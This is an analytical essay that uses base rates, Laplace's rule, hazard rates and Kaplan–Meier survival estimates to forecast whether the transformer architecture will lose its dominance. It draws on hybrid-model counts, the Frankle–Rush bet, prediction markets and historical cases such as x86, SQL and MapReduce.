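| Full attention in every layer | 4 |
| Attention in most layers, not counting linear attention | 22 |
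| Attention in most layers, counting linear attention | 32 |
| Attention in at least one layer | 35 |

The transformer's share falls below half only under the strictest requirement. Of the 31 models that fail it, 18 use attention in every layer but limit it to nearby or selected tokens in most or all layers. The other 13 are hybrids, of which ten use linear attention in most layers, two rely mainly on Mamba-2, and one relies mainly on short convolutions.

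The gallery is one man's selection, and nearly all of it is open models. It lists each release separately, so a design that several companies reuse appears more than once. At least three of the 13 hybrids are adaptations of Qwen or Kimi models. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish which layers their models use, and any of them may have adopted hybrids without announcing it. The count is therefore better evidence about new open models than about the models most people use.

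### Kaiser, Jones and the case for a successor

Several of the transformer's inventors are looking for its successor. Noam Shazeer left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. In covering the move, Huxiu summarised the case against the transformer, citing a Google DeepMind paper. On this view, the transformer is poor at maintaining an internal state that changes over time, a long context is not a stable memory, and reasoning in text resembles searching through old notes.

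Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation required for full attention must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. Linear attention avoids this limit only because it calculates something different.

Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, took opposite sides at a public event in San Francisco on May 5, 2026. Kaiser, who later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued for the transformer. Jones, now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, joined the "post-transformer" side with Adrian Kosowski of the start-up Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI.

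Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) billed the event as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match, with an applause meter to pick the winner, so it was closer to entertainment than to a scientific test. Pathway organised it, and the company's chief executive was one of the two moderators. Pathway is also developing an architecture called Dragon Hatchling that it hopes will succeed the transformer. The invitation promised a discussion of what transformers got right and what was starting to break at scale.

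Kaiser's own position is less one-sided than his role that evening. In the podcast interview *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, Effron says that Kaiser uses OpenAI's coding tool daily and credits it with making his research ten times as productive. Kaiser also doubted whether transformers can generalise as people do. Jones, who holds the other view, co-founded Sakana AI and works there on systems beyond the transformer.

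The challengers' "post-transformer" products retain parts of the transformer. Liquid AI's October 2026 model uses attention in 11 of its 24 layers and short convolutions in the other 13.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that "a Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market, reproduces the proposition, which names no benchmarks and does not define "Transformer-like". One user complained that the wager's own website gave no details either.

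Rush explained his side in a podcast interview with Potts (2022). He was impressed by S4, an early state-space model. He had also prepared a talk on what was new about transformers after five years and concluded that nothing important was, so code from 2017 would still look familiar. He wanted to believe that a small laboratory could come up with something radically new.

Even so, he expected to lose, because training a very large model takes years of planning, which makes companies cautious, and because chip makers would build the transformer into their hardware, making alternatives even harder to try. He called the bet as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. Barber describes a similar obstacle from an engineer's perspective. A researcher can reasonably test a new kind of attention that runs 10% slower than the old one, but not one that runs ten times slower,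 so somebody has to write fast software for it before anyone can tell whether the idea is good.

Forecasters also followed the wager. The figures below are the chances they gave Frankle's side.

| Site | Date | Chance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
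| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

A gap of more than 30 points is large for two questions about the same event, and the difference in their wording doesn't explain it. Manifold uses the wager's phrase "Transformer-like", which makes it easier to count hybrids than Metaculus's "transformer models". Someone who thinks a hybrid such as Kimi K3 is no longer a transformer should give Frankle a lower chance, so the looser wording should make Manifold's figure the higher one.

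The comments on Manifold lean the same way. When one user asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, another gave a qualified yes. A third reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models and said Rush would count them if the experts were transformers.

Thin trading is a more likely cause. Anyone who believed the 98% on Metaculus could have bought Frankle's side on Manifold at 64% in April 2026 and expected to gain more than half of their stake by January, but few did because the winnings were play money. Another Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, stood at only 15% that month. That is hard to reconcile with a 36% chance of Rush winning a year before that deadline, but the 15% is weak evidence because only six people had traded in the market. Uncertainty about how the two men would judge a close case may also have kept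 some traders away.

Two other Manifold questions have clearer rules for close cases. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mostly through attention layers, including linear ones. Kimi K3 qualifies easily, while Nemotron 3 Super, which uses Mamba-2 in 40 of its 48 layers, does not. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts a model as something else only if it differs from the transformer as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. Nemotron's status under that rule is debatable because Mamba-2 is a kind of recurrent network, but the market's creator promised to decide unclear cases in the transformer's favour.

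Frankle will almost certainly win the bet in January. For Rush to win, models unlike the transformer would need to lead on most language tests, and GPT, Claude and Gemini are still transformers by every public account. If a leading company turned out to be using a hybrid, the bet's term "Transformer-like" would probably cover it.

### Dating the spell

Transformers such as GPT and BERT replaced recurrent networks as the standard design for new language models in 2018 and 2019, so their dominance in language modeling began about a year after the transformer was invented. It is less certain when full attention in every layer lost its lead. Many large open models, such as MiniMax-M2, still used it in 2025, but by the second half of 2026 only about one in nine new open models did.

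| Technology | Measure | Dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, including hybrids | New language models | about 2018 | unfinished | about 8 years so far |
| Full attention in every layer | New open language models | about 2018 | about 2026 (late 2025 to mid-2026) | about 8 years |

The two rows overlap, so a count of cases should include only one of them. Full attention in every layer is like row storage in databases, which vendors replaced with column storage while customers kept writing SQL. Similarly, a programmer who sends text to a hybrid model notices little except a lower price and room for longer documents. But people who study the model's internals or write the software that runs it have to learn a largely new design.

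## Counting the cases

The histories of hardware, programming and machine learning contain 14 technologies that lead their fields or once did, excluding the transformer, whose future is being forecast. Several, such as x86, have periods of dominance that can be dated in more than one way, so the table has one row per technology and lists the alternative dates in the last column. To allow exact calculations, the table uses 1985 for "mid-1980s", 1988 for "late 1980s" and 1998 for "late 1990s", and counts periods that haven't ended as running to 2026.

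| Technology | Kind | Dominant from | Displaced | Years | Other datings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent translation networks | AI method | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | 3 at Google |
| Lisp machines | Hardware | 1984 | 1988 | 4 | |
| MapReduce | Programming model | 2004 | 2011 | 7 | 7 outside Google |
| Hand-designed image features | AI method | 2005 | 2013 | 8 | 11 if from 2002 |
| Convolutional networks | AI method | 2013 | 2022 | 9 | Unfinished, 13 so far |
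| Expert systems | AI method | 1982 | 1994 | 12 | 8 to 16 |
| Phrase-based translation | AI method | 2005 | 2017 | 12 | 9 to 10 at Google |
| Vector supercomputers | Hardware | 1980 | 1995 | 15 | 11 if from 1984 |
| Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures | AI method | 1988 | 2012 | 24 | 32 for hidden Markov models of any kind |
| Microprocessor supercomputers without accelerators | Hardware | 1995 | 2025 | 30 | 27 by total performance |
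| Supercomputers with accelerators | Hardware | 2025 | Unfinished | 1 | 4 by total performance |
| MPI | Programming model | 1998 | Unfinished | 28 | |
| SQL databases | Programming model | 1988 | Unfinished | 38 | 31 if from 1995 |
| x86 in PCs | Hardware | 1985 | Unfinished | 41 | Servers: 26 by number, 20 by revenue. Ended: 15 in accelerated servers, 25 across all devices |

Ten of the 14 spells have ended, five of them within ten years. Supercomputers with accelerators have led for only a year, so nobody knows yet whether their lead will last ten. Without that spell, the share that ended within ten years is five of 13, or 38%.

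The share replaced within ten years is one in four for hardware, one in three for programming models and three in six for AI methods. This apparent pattern rests on very few cases. If convolutional networks still lead, the AI share drops to one in three, the same as for programming models.

### Laplace's rule

One displacement in three cases is much weaker evidence than 100 in 300, although the share is the same. In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple correction, the rule of succession. If an event happened in *r* of *n* past cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

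(*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every value of the underlying chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call it the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of how to reason from repeated instances to the next one.

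For all 13 cases the rule gives 6/15, or 40%. For hardware it gives 2/6 (33%), for programming models 2/5 (40%) and for AI methods 4/8 (50%). The imaginary cases pull the estimates for small groups towards one half, so the gap between hardware and AI methods shrinks from 25 percentage points to 17.

By the same reasoning, five displacements in 13 cases give a 90% probability that the underlying chance lies between about 21% and 61%. This range is too narrow because it assumes that the cases are independent, whereas three developments account for seven of the ten displacements. Deep networks ended the dominance of Gaussian mixtures, hand-designed image features and phrase-based translation, all between 2012 and 2017. The transformer then overtook recurrent networks and, at least in research, convolutional ones. Cheap microprocessors replaced both vector supercomputers and Lisp machines.

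When applied to years instead of cases, Laplace's rule also gives results that depend on the unit of time. Supercomputers with accelerators have held the lead for one year. If each year is a trial, the rule gives a 1/3 chance that they lose it next year. If each month is a trial, they have survived 12 trials and have a 13/25 chance of surviving 12 more, so the chance of losing the lead rises to 48%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain the problem and suggest a modified rule for events spread over time. Counting whole spells avoids this problem but ignores how long each one lasted.

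### Displacements per year at risk

The hazard rate uses those lengths. It is the chance that a technology still dominant at the start of a year loses its lead during that year, and the simplest estimate is

hazard rate = displacements / years at risk

A technology can be displaced in any year that it leads, so unfinished spells add to the total years but not to the displacements. The 14 spells total 230 years and include ten displacements, a rate of 10/230, or about 4.3% a year. If that rate were constant, the chance of losing the lead within ten years would be 1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰, or about 36%.

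| Kind | Ended within ten years | Laplace's rule | Displacements / years at risk | Hazard rate | Ten-year chance at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 of 4 (25%) | 33% | 3 / 91 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Programming models | 1 of 3 (33%) | 40% | 1 / 73 | 1.4% | 13% |
| AI methods | 3 of 6 (50%) | 50% | 6 / 66 | 9.1% | 61% |
| All | 5 of 13 (38%) | 40% | 10 / 230 | 4.3% | 36% |

The kinds of technology differ much more on this measure. SQL and MPI have led for a combined 66 years, but in the simple share they count only as two technologies that lasted ten years. Together with x86, they supply 107 of the 230 years, so these three technologies strongly influence the overall rate.

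The hazard rate for AI methods implies that 61% of spells end within ten years, but only half actually did. A constant rate would produce many very short spells and a few very long ones, whereas four of the six AI spells lasted between eight and 12 years. The two that lasted 12 fall just outside the ten-year window.

Leaving out the transformer also raises the rate for AI methods, because it is the only one in the case histories that is still undisputedly dominant. Every spell of dominance in the remaining group has ended. Including the transformer's eight years would make the rate 6/74, or 8.1% a year, and the ten-year chance of replacement 57%. The exclusion still makes sense for a forecast about the transformer, but the AI figures are probably a little too high as a description of AI methods in general.

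### The Kaplan–Meier method

A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. Medical researchers face a similar problem in survival studies, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance of surviving each step separately and assumes nothing about the rate in between. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives the formula. If *d* events occur after a given length of time, among *r* cases still under observation, the chance of getting past that point is 1 − *d*/*r*. The chance of surviving past any later point is the product of these fractions up to that point.

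An unfinished case counts among the *r* for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops out. It never counts as an event. For the 14 technologies, the calculation runs as follows:

| Years in the lead | Cases still observed | Lost the lead | Chance of getting past this point | Chance of still leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 7 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 77% |
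| 8 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 70% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 62% |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 46% |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 39% |
| 24 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 21% |

The number of cases falls from 14 to 12 after the first year because recurrent translation networks had lost their lead and supercomputers with accelerators have only one year of data. MPI drops out after 28 years because its data end there.

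By this estimate, 38% of dominant technologies lose their lead within ten years, and the median spell is 12 years. The 38% barely differs from the simple share because only one unfinished spell is shorter than ten years. The ten-year figure would wrongly rise to five in ten, or 50%, if all four unfinished spells were left out, and to six in 14, or 43%, if they were treated as ending in 2026.

The table also covers technologies that had already led for a decade. Of the eight spells that lasted more than ten years, three ended before year 20. That is 38%, the same share as ended in the first ten years, though the set is small.

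Later rows are much less reliable. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting off a survival curve where fewer than five patients remain, which here means after year 24. The survival curve also assumes that unfinished cases are as likely to be replaced as other cases of the same age. That is doubtful, since the three longest unfinished spells belong to an instruction set, a query language and a programming standard, while six of the ten finished spells belong to AI methods.

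### Changing one date or one definition

Two of the dates are especially open to dispute. Convolutional networks may still lead in image recognition, and expert systems may have lost their lead in 1990 instead of 1994. Deep networks of any design could also be counted as one technology, which has led image recognition for 13 years and translation for nine, and still leads both.

| Version | Ended within ten years | Laplace's rule | Constant hazard rate | Kaplan–Meier |
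|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 5 of 13 (38%) | 40% | 36% | 38% |
| Convolutional networks still lead | 4 of 13 (31%) | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| Expert systems lost their lead in 1990 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 47% | 36% | 46% |
| Deep networks are one technology | 3 of 12 (25%) | 29% | 29% | 23% |

Moving a single date by a few years shifts the estimate by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. The choice among the four methods usually matters less, though the hazard rate barely changes with the date change for expert systems, because it does not depend on whether a spell lasted more or less than ten years.

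Redefining the technology has the largest effect. It lowers the figure for AI methods from three in six to one in five, because only hand-designed image features still have a spell of under ten years. This version also brings the transformer back into the count indirectly, because the spells of deep networks include the years in which transformers led.

### One technique per decade

Journalists and investors have produced their own counts, often with a regular rhythm. For MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, downloaded every abstract in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, up to November 2018, and tracked which words became more or less common. Words such as "logic" and "rule" declined, while "data" and "network" grew. The article ended with a list of the leading technique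 in each decade:

| Decade | Technique |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks |
| 2000s | Support vector machines |
| 2010s | Neural networks |

Symbolic approaches and knowledge-based systems, such as expert systems, use explicit statements and rules. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades, which would mean that the era of deep learning might soon end.

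The list appears to support him strongly. The leading technique changed at all five turns of the decade, so Laplace's rule gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of another change in the 2020s.

Seven years into the decade, the forecast looks wrong. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which counts topics at AI conferences from 2017 to 2025, finds that large language models, which are deep networks, overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic in 2024 and were the topic of about 1,296 papers in 2025. At the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on them rose from five in 2022 to 447 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which analyses more than 100,000 papers, also finds exponential growth in topics related to language models. *From inference to prediction*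 (2026) finds exponential growth of deep learning across the sciences outside computer science.

By Hao's account, Domingos said only that the era of deep learning "may" end, and three years of the decade remain. He was closer to the truth about particular designs, since transformers replaced convolutional networks in much of image research. But his main claim was about the end of deep learning, which now has a much larger share of AI research than it had when he spoke.

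The list makes turnover look faster than it was, partly because its format allows only one technique per decade. Hao's data began only in 1993, so the first three entries must come from general knowledge of the field. For the 1990s and 2000s, the article describes "steady competition" among several methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, so probably none of them ever had half of the new papers.

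The entries also differ in breadth. "Neural networks" is a family of dozens of designs, while support vector machines are a single method. Grouping the narrow entries into equally broad ones puts the 1970s and 1980s under symbolic AI and the 1990s and 2000s under statistical learning. That leaves three changes in the dominant approach in about 50 years, and each approach lasted closer to 20 years than ten.

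Studies of language processing papers show how hard it is to date even one of these entries. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) finds that the influence of support vector machines peaked in 2004, when they ranked first among algorithms, but fell sharply only after 2015. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles* (2020) puts their peak in 2015. The two studies measure influence differently, the first by which algorithms papers mention together.

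### New eras and paradigms

In *What's Next in Computing?* (2016), the investor Chris Dixon argued that a new era of computing begins every 10 to 15 years. He dated each era from the product that set off rapid growth: the IBM PC in 1981, the first popular web browser in 1993, and the iPhone and Android in 2007–8. The gaps between these dates are 12 years and 14 or 15 years.

Two gaps are weak evidence of a pattern, and their lengths depend on when each era is said to begin. Dixon separates a slow "gestation phase" from the growth that follows, so on this account the PC era does not start with the Apple II in 1977. If it did, the first gap would be 16 years.

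Dixon's rule implied that the next era would begin between about 2017 and 2023, and ChatGPT arrived just inside that window, in late 2022. The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell* also lists one era per decade, from mainframes in the 1960s to smartphones in the 2010s, and suggests generative AI for the 2020s. Dixon's timing was fairly good, but the new platforms he described were cars, drones, household devices, wearables and headsets, which AI would make useful. None of those has yet had an effect like the smartphone's. He also acknowledged that the pattern might already have ended.

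Even if a new era begins every 10 to 15 years, it does not necessarily displace older technology. The web did not replace the PC, which most people used to reach it, and x86 has led among PCs through every era since 1981. The computer designer Gordon Bell made a similar claim in *Bell’s Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, that a new class of computer forms about every decade, but he also dated when classes died out. Mainframes appeared in the early 1950s and were displaced by machines built from many microprocessors around 1995, more than 40 years later, although they occupy only the 1960s in the usual list of eras. PCs, by contrast, had absorbed the workstation class of the 1980s by 1990. Bell also has clusters replacing vector supercomputers from the mid-1990s, which agrees with the date in the table.

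The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wrote in *Post 45* (2022) that it takes "10-30 years to go through a paradigm". He was arguing that human-level AI could arrive within his lifetime even if deep learning turned out to be a fad, and he gave no data for the figure. The six AI spells in the table lasted 1, 8, 9, 12, 12 and 24 years, so half are below his range and none is above it. But "paradigm" usually means something broader than a method for translating or for describing images, and Nanda seems to use it in the broader sense, since he names deep learning as one paradigm. The approaches in the broad version of Hao's list last about 20 years, which fits his range well.

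### Larger samples

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) uses a more systematic set of cases. It covers seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. For each market, it includes every platform technology ever sold, even those that never got beyond a niche, which gives 36 technologies and 1,942 technology-years of data. It defines a platform technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs count as different technologies, while floppy disks and hard disks both count as magnetic storage.

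They distinguished three things that a new technology might do:

- It might perform better than the old one.
- A company that uses it might overtake the company with the largest market share.
- Products based on it might outsell products based on the old technology, which is displacement in the sense of the table.

Of the 36 technologies, 45% did none of these. A third only performed better, and 22%, or about eight, also unseated the largest company. Sood and Tellis did not analyse sales separately, because a change in sales generally accompanied or soon followed a change of leading company.

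These percentages describe successful challengers, so comparing them with the table, which describes displaced leaders, requires a rough conversion. The records for the seven markets run from 53 years for printers to 127 for lighting, so together they cover between 445 and 815 years. Eight displacements in that time is between 1.0% and 1.8% a year, or roughly 9 to 17% in ten years, which is less than half the rate among the 14 computing technologies.

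Part of the difference must come from how broadly a technology is defined. Sood and Tellis did not count new designs or components that used the same scientific principle, so by their standard every modern processor, x86 or Arm, would be one technology. Their rate is therefore a better guide to changes as large as the move from vacuum tubes to semiconductors than to changes of architecture.

Sood and Tellis also checked whether unfinished cases were distorting their results. Technologies introduced before 1960 had more time to overtake a leader, but later ones did so more often. The researchers added that even the later group had at least 40 years. That cannot be true of its newest members, such as OLED screens, so some of the 45% may still succeed.

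They also found four cases in which an older technology fell behind in performance and later regained the lead, but no reversals in sales or in the leading company. Incandescent bulbs outsold rivals for decades after better lamps appeared. This matters for measuring dominance in AI, because the lead in test results, like the lead in lamp efficiency, can change several times while most users stay with the same technology.

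Data on software projects cover more cases, but they measure abandonment rather than replacement. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) uses the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate that scientific software projects survive an average of 6.44 years within a 15-year window, with averages of 7.91 years for mathematics and 5.74 for computer science. The same calculation for the 14 technologies gives about 11 years out of 15. The gap is unsurprising, because a technology enters the table only after it has beaten its rivals, whereas most software projects never become dominant.

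Programming languages would provide a larger sample, but the available lists tend to cover famous ones. In *programming language life expectancy*, Cook (2017) took eight languages and predicted, half in jest, that each would survive for as many more years as it had already existed. He predicted that Go, the youngest, would die in 2025, but it is still widely used. All eight were alive when Cook wrote, so the list cannot show how often languages die. He also doubted that anyone could date a language's death, since he would count Lisp as alive even if people were using only its descendant Clojure.

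Lists of popular topics can be hard to compare because they are compiled in different ways. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) derived ten leading topics from 54,000 abstracts and compared them with a list from 2007. Only support vector machines appeared on both. This does not mean that 90% of leading methods disappear in ten years, because the two lists covered different things. The older list came from a survey of experts and included only models, while the newer one came from word counts and included terms such as "data set" and "objective function", which had stayed in use throughout.

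### Which cases count as similar

The share of technologies that lost their lead within ten years depends on the group counted. It was 38% overall, 50% among AI methods, 25% among hardware, perhaps 9 to 17% among the platform technologies of Sood and Tellis, and two out of two among neural network designs. All these rates can be correct, but they imply different odds for the transformer, which is a neural network design, an AI method and a dominant computing technology.

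Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event depends on how one classifies it, and any event can be classified in many ways. People usually raise the problem against frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it as well. If he is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling 38% a personal degree of belief, because that belief still depends on a judgement about which past cases are relevant.

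Choosing the most specific class does not work either, because each added detail makes the cases more similar to the transformer but leaves fewer of them. The class "neural network designs that led their field" has two members whose lead has ended, and "neural network designs that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on" has none. The class of all technologies is large, but it includes cases as unlike the transformer as painkillers.

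A forecaster can at least name the reference class before calculating its rate, and also report the rates for two or three other classes. The differences between these rates are a fairer measure of the uncertainty than the range from Laplace's rule, which assumes the chosen class is the right one. If every reasonable class gives a rate between 25% and 50%, a forecast of 5% or 90% needs a strong argument from the details of the case.

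### How the cases got onto the list

The 14 technologies were chosen because they are well known, well documented and instructive, not drawn at random. The selection deliberately includes both technologies that lost their dominance and ones that kept it for a long time, so the overall share of 38% partly reflects that mixture.

Lisp machines and Hadoop are easy to remember because they left behind bankruptcies, angry essays and conference talks. Ethernet in office networks, TCP/IP on the internet and C in operating systems have led for decades without attracting much attention. Counting those three as survivors would lower the share of technologies replaced within ten years from five in 13 (38%) to five in 16 (31%).

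Stories also overrepresent cases in which a newcomer with a cheap, inferior product overtakes a large company that ignored it, as in a popular theory of disruption. Sood and Tellis found that newcomers with initially inferior technologies caused only 8% of the cases where one technology overtook another in performance, and 25% of the changes of leading company. Established companies caused 62% of those changes.

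Technologies that led only briefly are also easy to forget, and omitting them makes the share replaced within ten years look too low. Recurrent translation networks led for about a year, and few people outside the field noticed. The table also leaves out hybrid speech recognisers, which led from about 2012 to 2020, because their years overlap with those of hidden Markov models as a whole. Counting them as another spell of under ten years, and including the three quiet survivors, makes the share six in 17, or 35%.

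One way to reduce the bias is to follow a field from one leader to the next, so that each technology is listed because it succeeded the last one, not because it is memorable. The table does this for supercomputers, image recognition and machine translation. Of the six finished spells in those fields, three lasted less than ten years: hand-designed image features, convolutional networks and recurrent translation networks. The leaders are easy to date because all three fields have had regular public rankings or contests. Contests also make it easy to see that a new method is better and to switch to it, so fields with such good records may change leaders more often than the rest of computing.

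## Why some technologies lasted

The instruction set x86, the query language SQL and the message-passing standard MPI have each led for more than 25 years, while recurrent translation networks led for about one year. Several explanations are plausible, and 14 technologies are too few to distinguish between them statistically. But a single case can show that a proposed cause is not enough to keep a technology in the lead, or that a technology can last without it.

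### Software and skills built around the leader

Anderson and Tushman, whose definition of dominance uses the 50% threshold, gave the best-known account of how industries settle on one design and later abandon it. Their 1990 paper covers cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In the cycle they describe, a technical breakthrough starts an "era of ferment" in which many versions compete. One version then becomes the standard, and small improvements follow until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

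When patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally emerged. The original breakthrough never became the standard, and the version that did was behind the best technology available. Both findings fit computing fairly well. x86 won the PC market even though RISC chips were faster, and today's language models differ from the 2017 transformer in most details.

Anderson and Tushman also found that the length of the competition depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills. They had predicted a longer competition when it made those skills worthless. But image recognition researchers had more to relearn than speech researchers and still switched faster. Existing skills seem to do little to delay a switch when a laboratory can learn the new method in a few months from published code.

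Software does more to keep a technology in use, but mainly when many separate companies own that software. A PC owner who needs ten programs, each with an independent 90% chance of being available for a new instruction set, has a 35% chance of finding all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). That owner will probably stay with x86. Google could abandon MapReduce within a few years because it owned all the jobs that ran on it. Apple could likewise move the Mac to Arm because it controlled the operating system.

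Transformers are closer to the MapReduce case. The companies that train the leading models write much of their own software and can change the architecture without asking their customers. Rewriting that software is expensive, but each company can make that decision on its own.

### Interfaces that hide changes beneath them

Of the technologies in the count that are still dominant, SQL, the x86 instruction set and MPI have been dominant the longest. All three are interfaces, the boundaries at which one part of a system makes requests of another. Engineers can change whatever lies below an interface without disturbing the programs above it. Intel redesigned the inside of x86 chips, database vendors changed how they stored tables, and supercomputer makers put new processors and networks under MPI.

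A common interface makes the technology below it easier to replace. Companies could leave Lisp machines within a few years because their programs were in Lisp, which also ran on Sun's cheaper workstations.

To last, an interface also has to hide the right details. High-Performance Fortran hid the movement of data between processors, but its compilers handled that movement badly. MapReduce hid machine failures, but programmers still had to split their work awkwardly into map and reduce functions.

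Most applications only exchange text with the model, so the transformer is below the interface. Researchers write their networks using general-purpose software libraries that also support many other designs. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Meta and several other leading developers use PyTorch, and Google uses its own JAX. The interface argument is therefore a reason to expect such libraries, and text as the way to address a model, to last a long time, but not a reason to expect the same of attention.

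### Absorbing a rival's best features

SQL systems added nested records and vector search, and x86 chips adopted RISC methods internally. Hidden Markov models remained the leading speech technology for about eight years after engineers replaced their Gaussian mixtures with neural networks.

Adopting new ideas did not always keep a technology dominant. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks, but within three years the transformer performed better by using attention without recurrence. Convolutional networks matched transformers in accuracy with some of the same design features, yet many researchers still switched to transformers. Hadoop's supporters built an SQL-like language on top of it, but Spark still overtook it.

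The difference is probably how hard it is to switch. A company with thousands of SQL queries gains a lot if its present database adds vector search, because it can avoid moving to another one. A researcher starting a new image model has little to move, so a convolutional network that has caught up is only as good as the alternative. Adopting rivals' features therefore helps a dominant technology much more when its users want to avoid switching than when they choose afresh for each project.

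Developers have added rival ideas such as linear attention and state-space layers to transformers, but they also start a new model every few months, so they have frequent chances to switch architectures. Absorbing rival ideas should therefore protect the transformer less than it protected SQL.

### The size of the advantage on a public test

Some challengers won after a large and public improvement over the leader. Others had a clear advantage and got nowhere.

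| Challenger and leader | Challenger's advantage on a shared test | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks against hand-designed image features | 16.4% error against 26.2% | Nearly all teams switched within two years |
| Deep networks against Gaussian mixtures in speech | 18.5% error against 27.4% | Deep networks took over at the leading companies |
| Transformer against recurrent translation networks | 2.7 BLEU points, with a seventh of the computation | Most teams switched within about a year |
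| Vision transformers against convolutional networks | None at equal computation | Many researchers switched |
| Alpha chips against x86 | 10 to 25% faster, and more than twice as fast on some programs | PC owners stayed with x86 |
| SQL systems against Hadoop | 3.2 times as fast on average | Companies went on adopting Hadoop for years |

A large margin on a public test was enough for the challenger to win in the first three rows, where the people reading the results could easily act on them. The Alpha chip's large margin was not enough, because its buyers would have had to replace their software. Vision transformers show that a challenger can win without any margin if it is more convenient in other ways.

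A test result also shows a technology's performance at only one point in time. Sood found that most technologies improve in irregular spurts, with long periods of no progress between them. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stopped improving and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after a large improvement almost 20 years later.

Language modelling has plenty of public tests, and researchers publish new designs quickly, as they did in image recognition in 2012. But a convincing result now costs much more. Three people could prove AlexNet's worth, while few laboratories can afford to test a new language model at the size that would convince the leading companies. A better design could therefore go unrecognised for some time.

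### New markets and the theory of disruption

Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that leading companies often fail because they serve their best customers well. These companies keep improving a product until it exceeds what ordinary customers need. Meanwhile, a cheaper, worse product attracts buyers the leaders don't care about, improves, and eventually takes the main market. His original evidence came mostly from makers of hard disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s.

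Christensen's theory of disruption became very popular before many people had tested it. The historian Jill Lepore attacked it in her New Yorker essay *The Disruption Machine* (2014). She wrote that a prediction from history is only as good as its evidence and the methods used to interpret it, and that Christensen's work met none of the conditions for historical proof. A 2014 Slate article called her rereading of his cases, including disk drives, the strongest part of the essay. Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory* argued that her criticism applied just as well to her own essay.

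Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh made a more systematic check in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took the 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked at least one expert on each whether it had four features the theory requires:

| Feature | Cases in which experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| The leaders were steadily improving their products | 31% |
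| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 78% |
| The leaders were able to respond | 39% |
| The leaders floundered | 38% |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. The experts may have been wrong about particular cases, but Christensen and his co-author had chosen these examples to illustrate the theory, so such a low result counts against it. The theory's forecasts also have a mixed record. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned disk-drive companies not to ignore 1.8-inch drives, and an executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed publicly. The executive was right, and manufacturers no longer make drives of that size.

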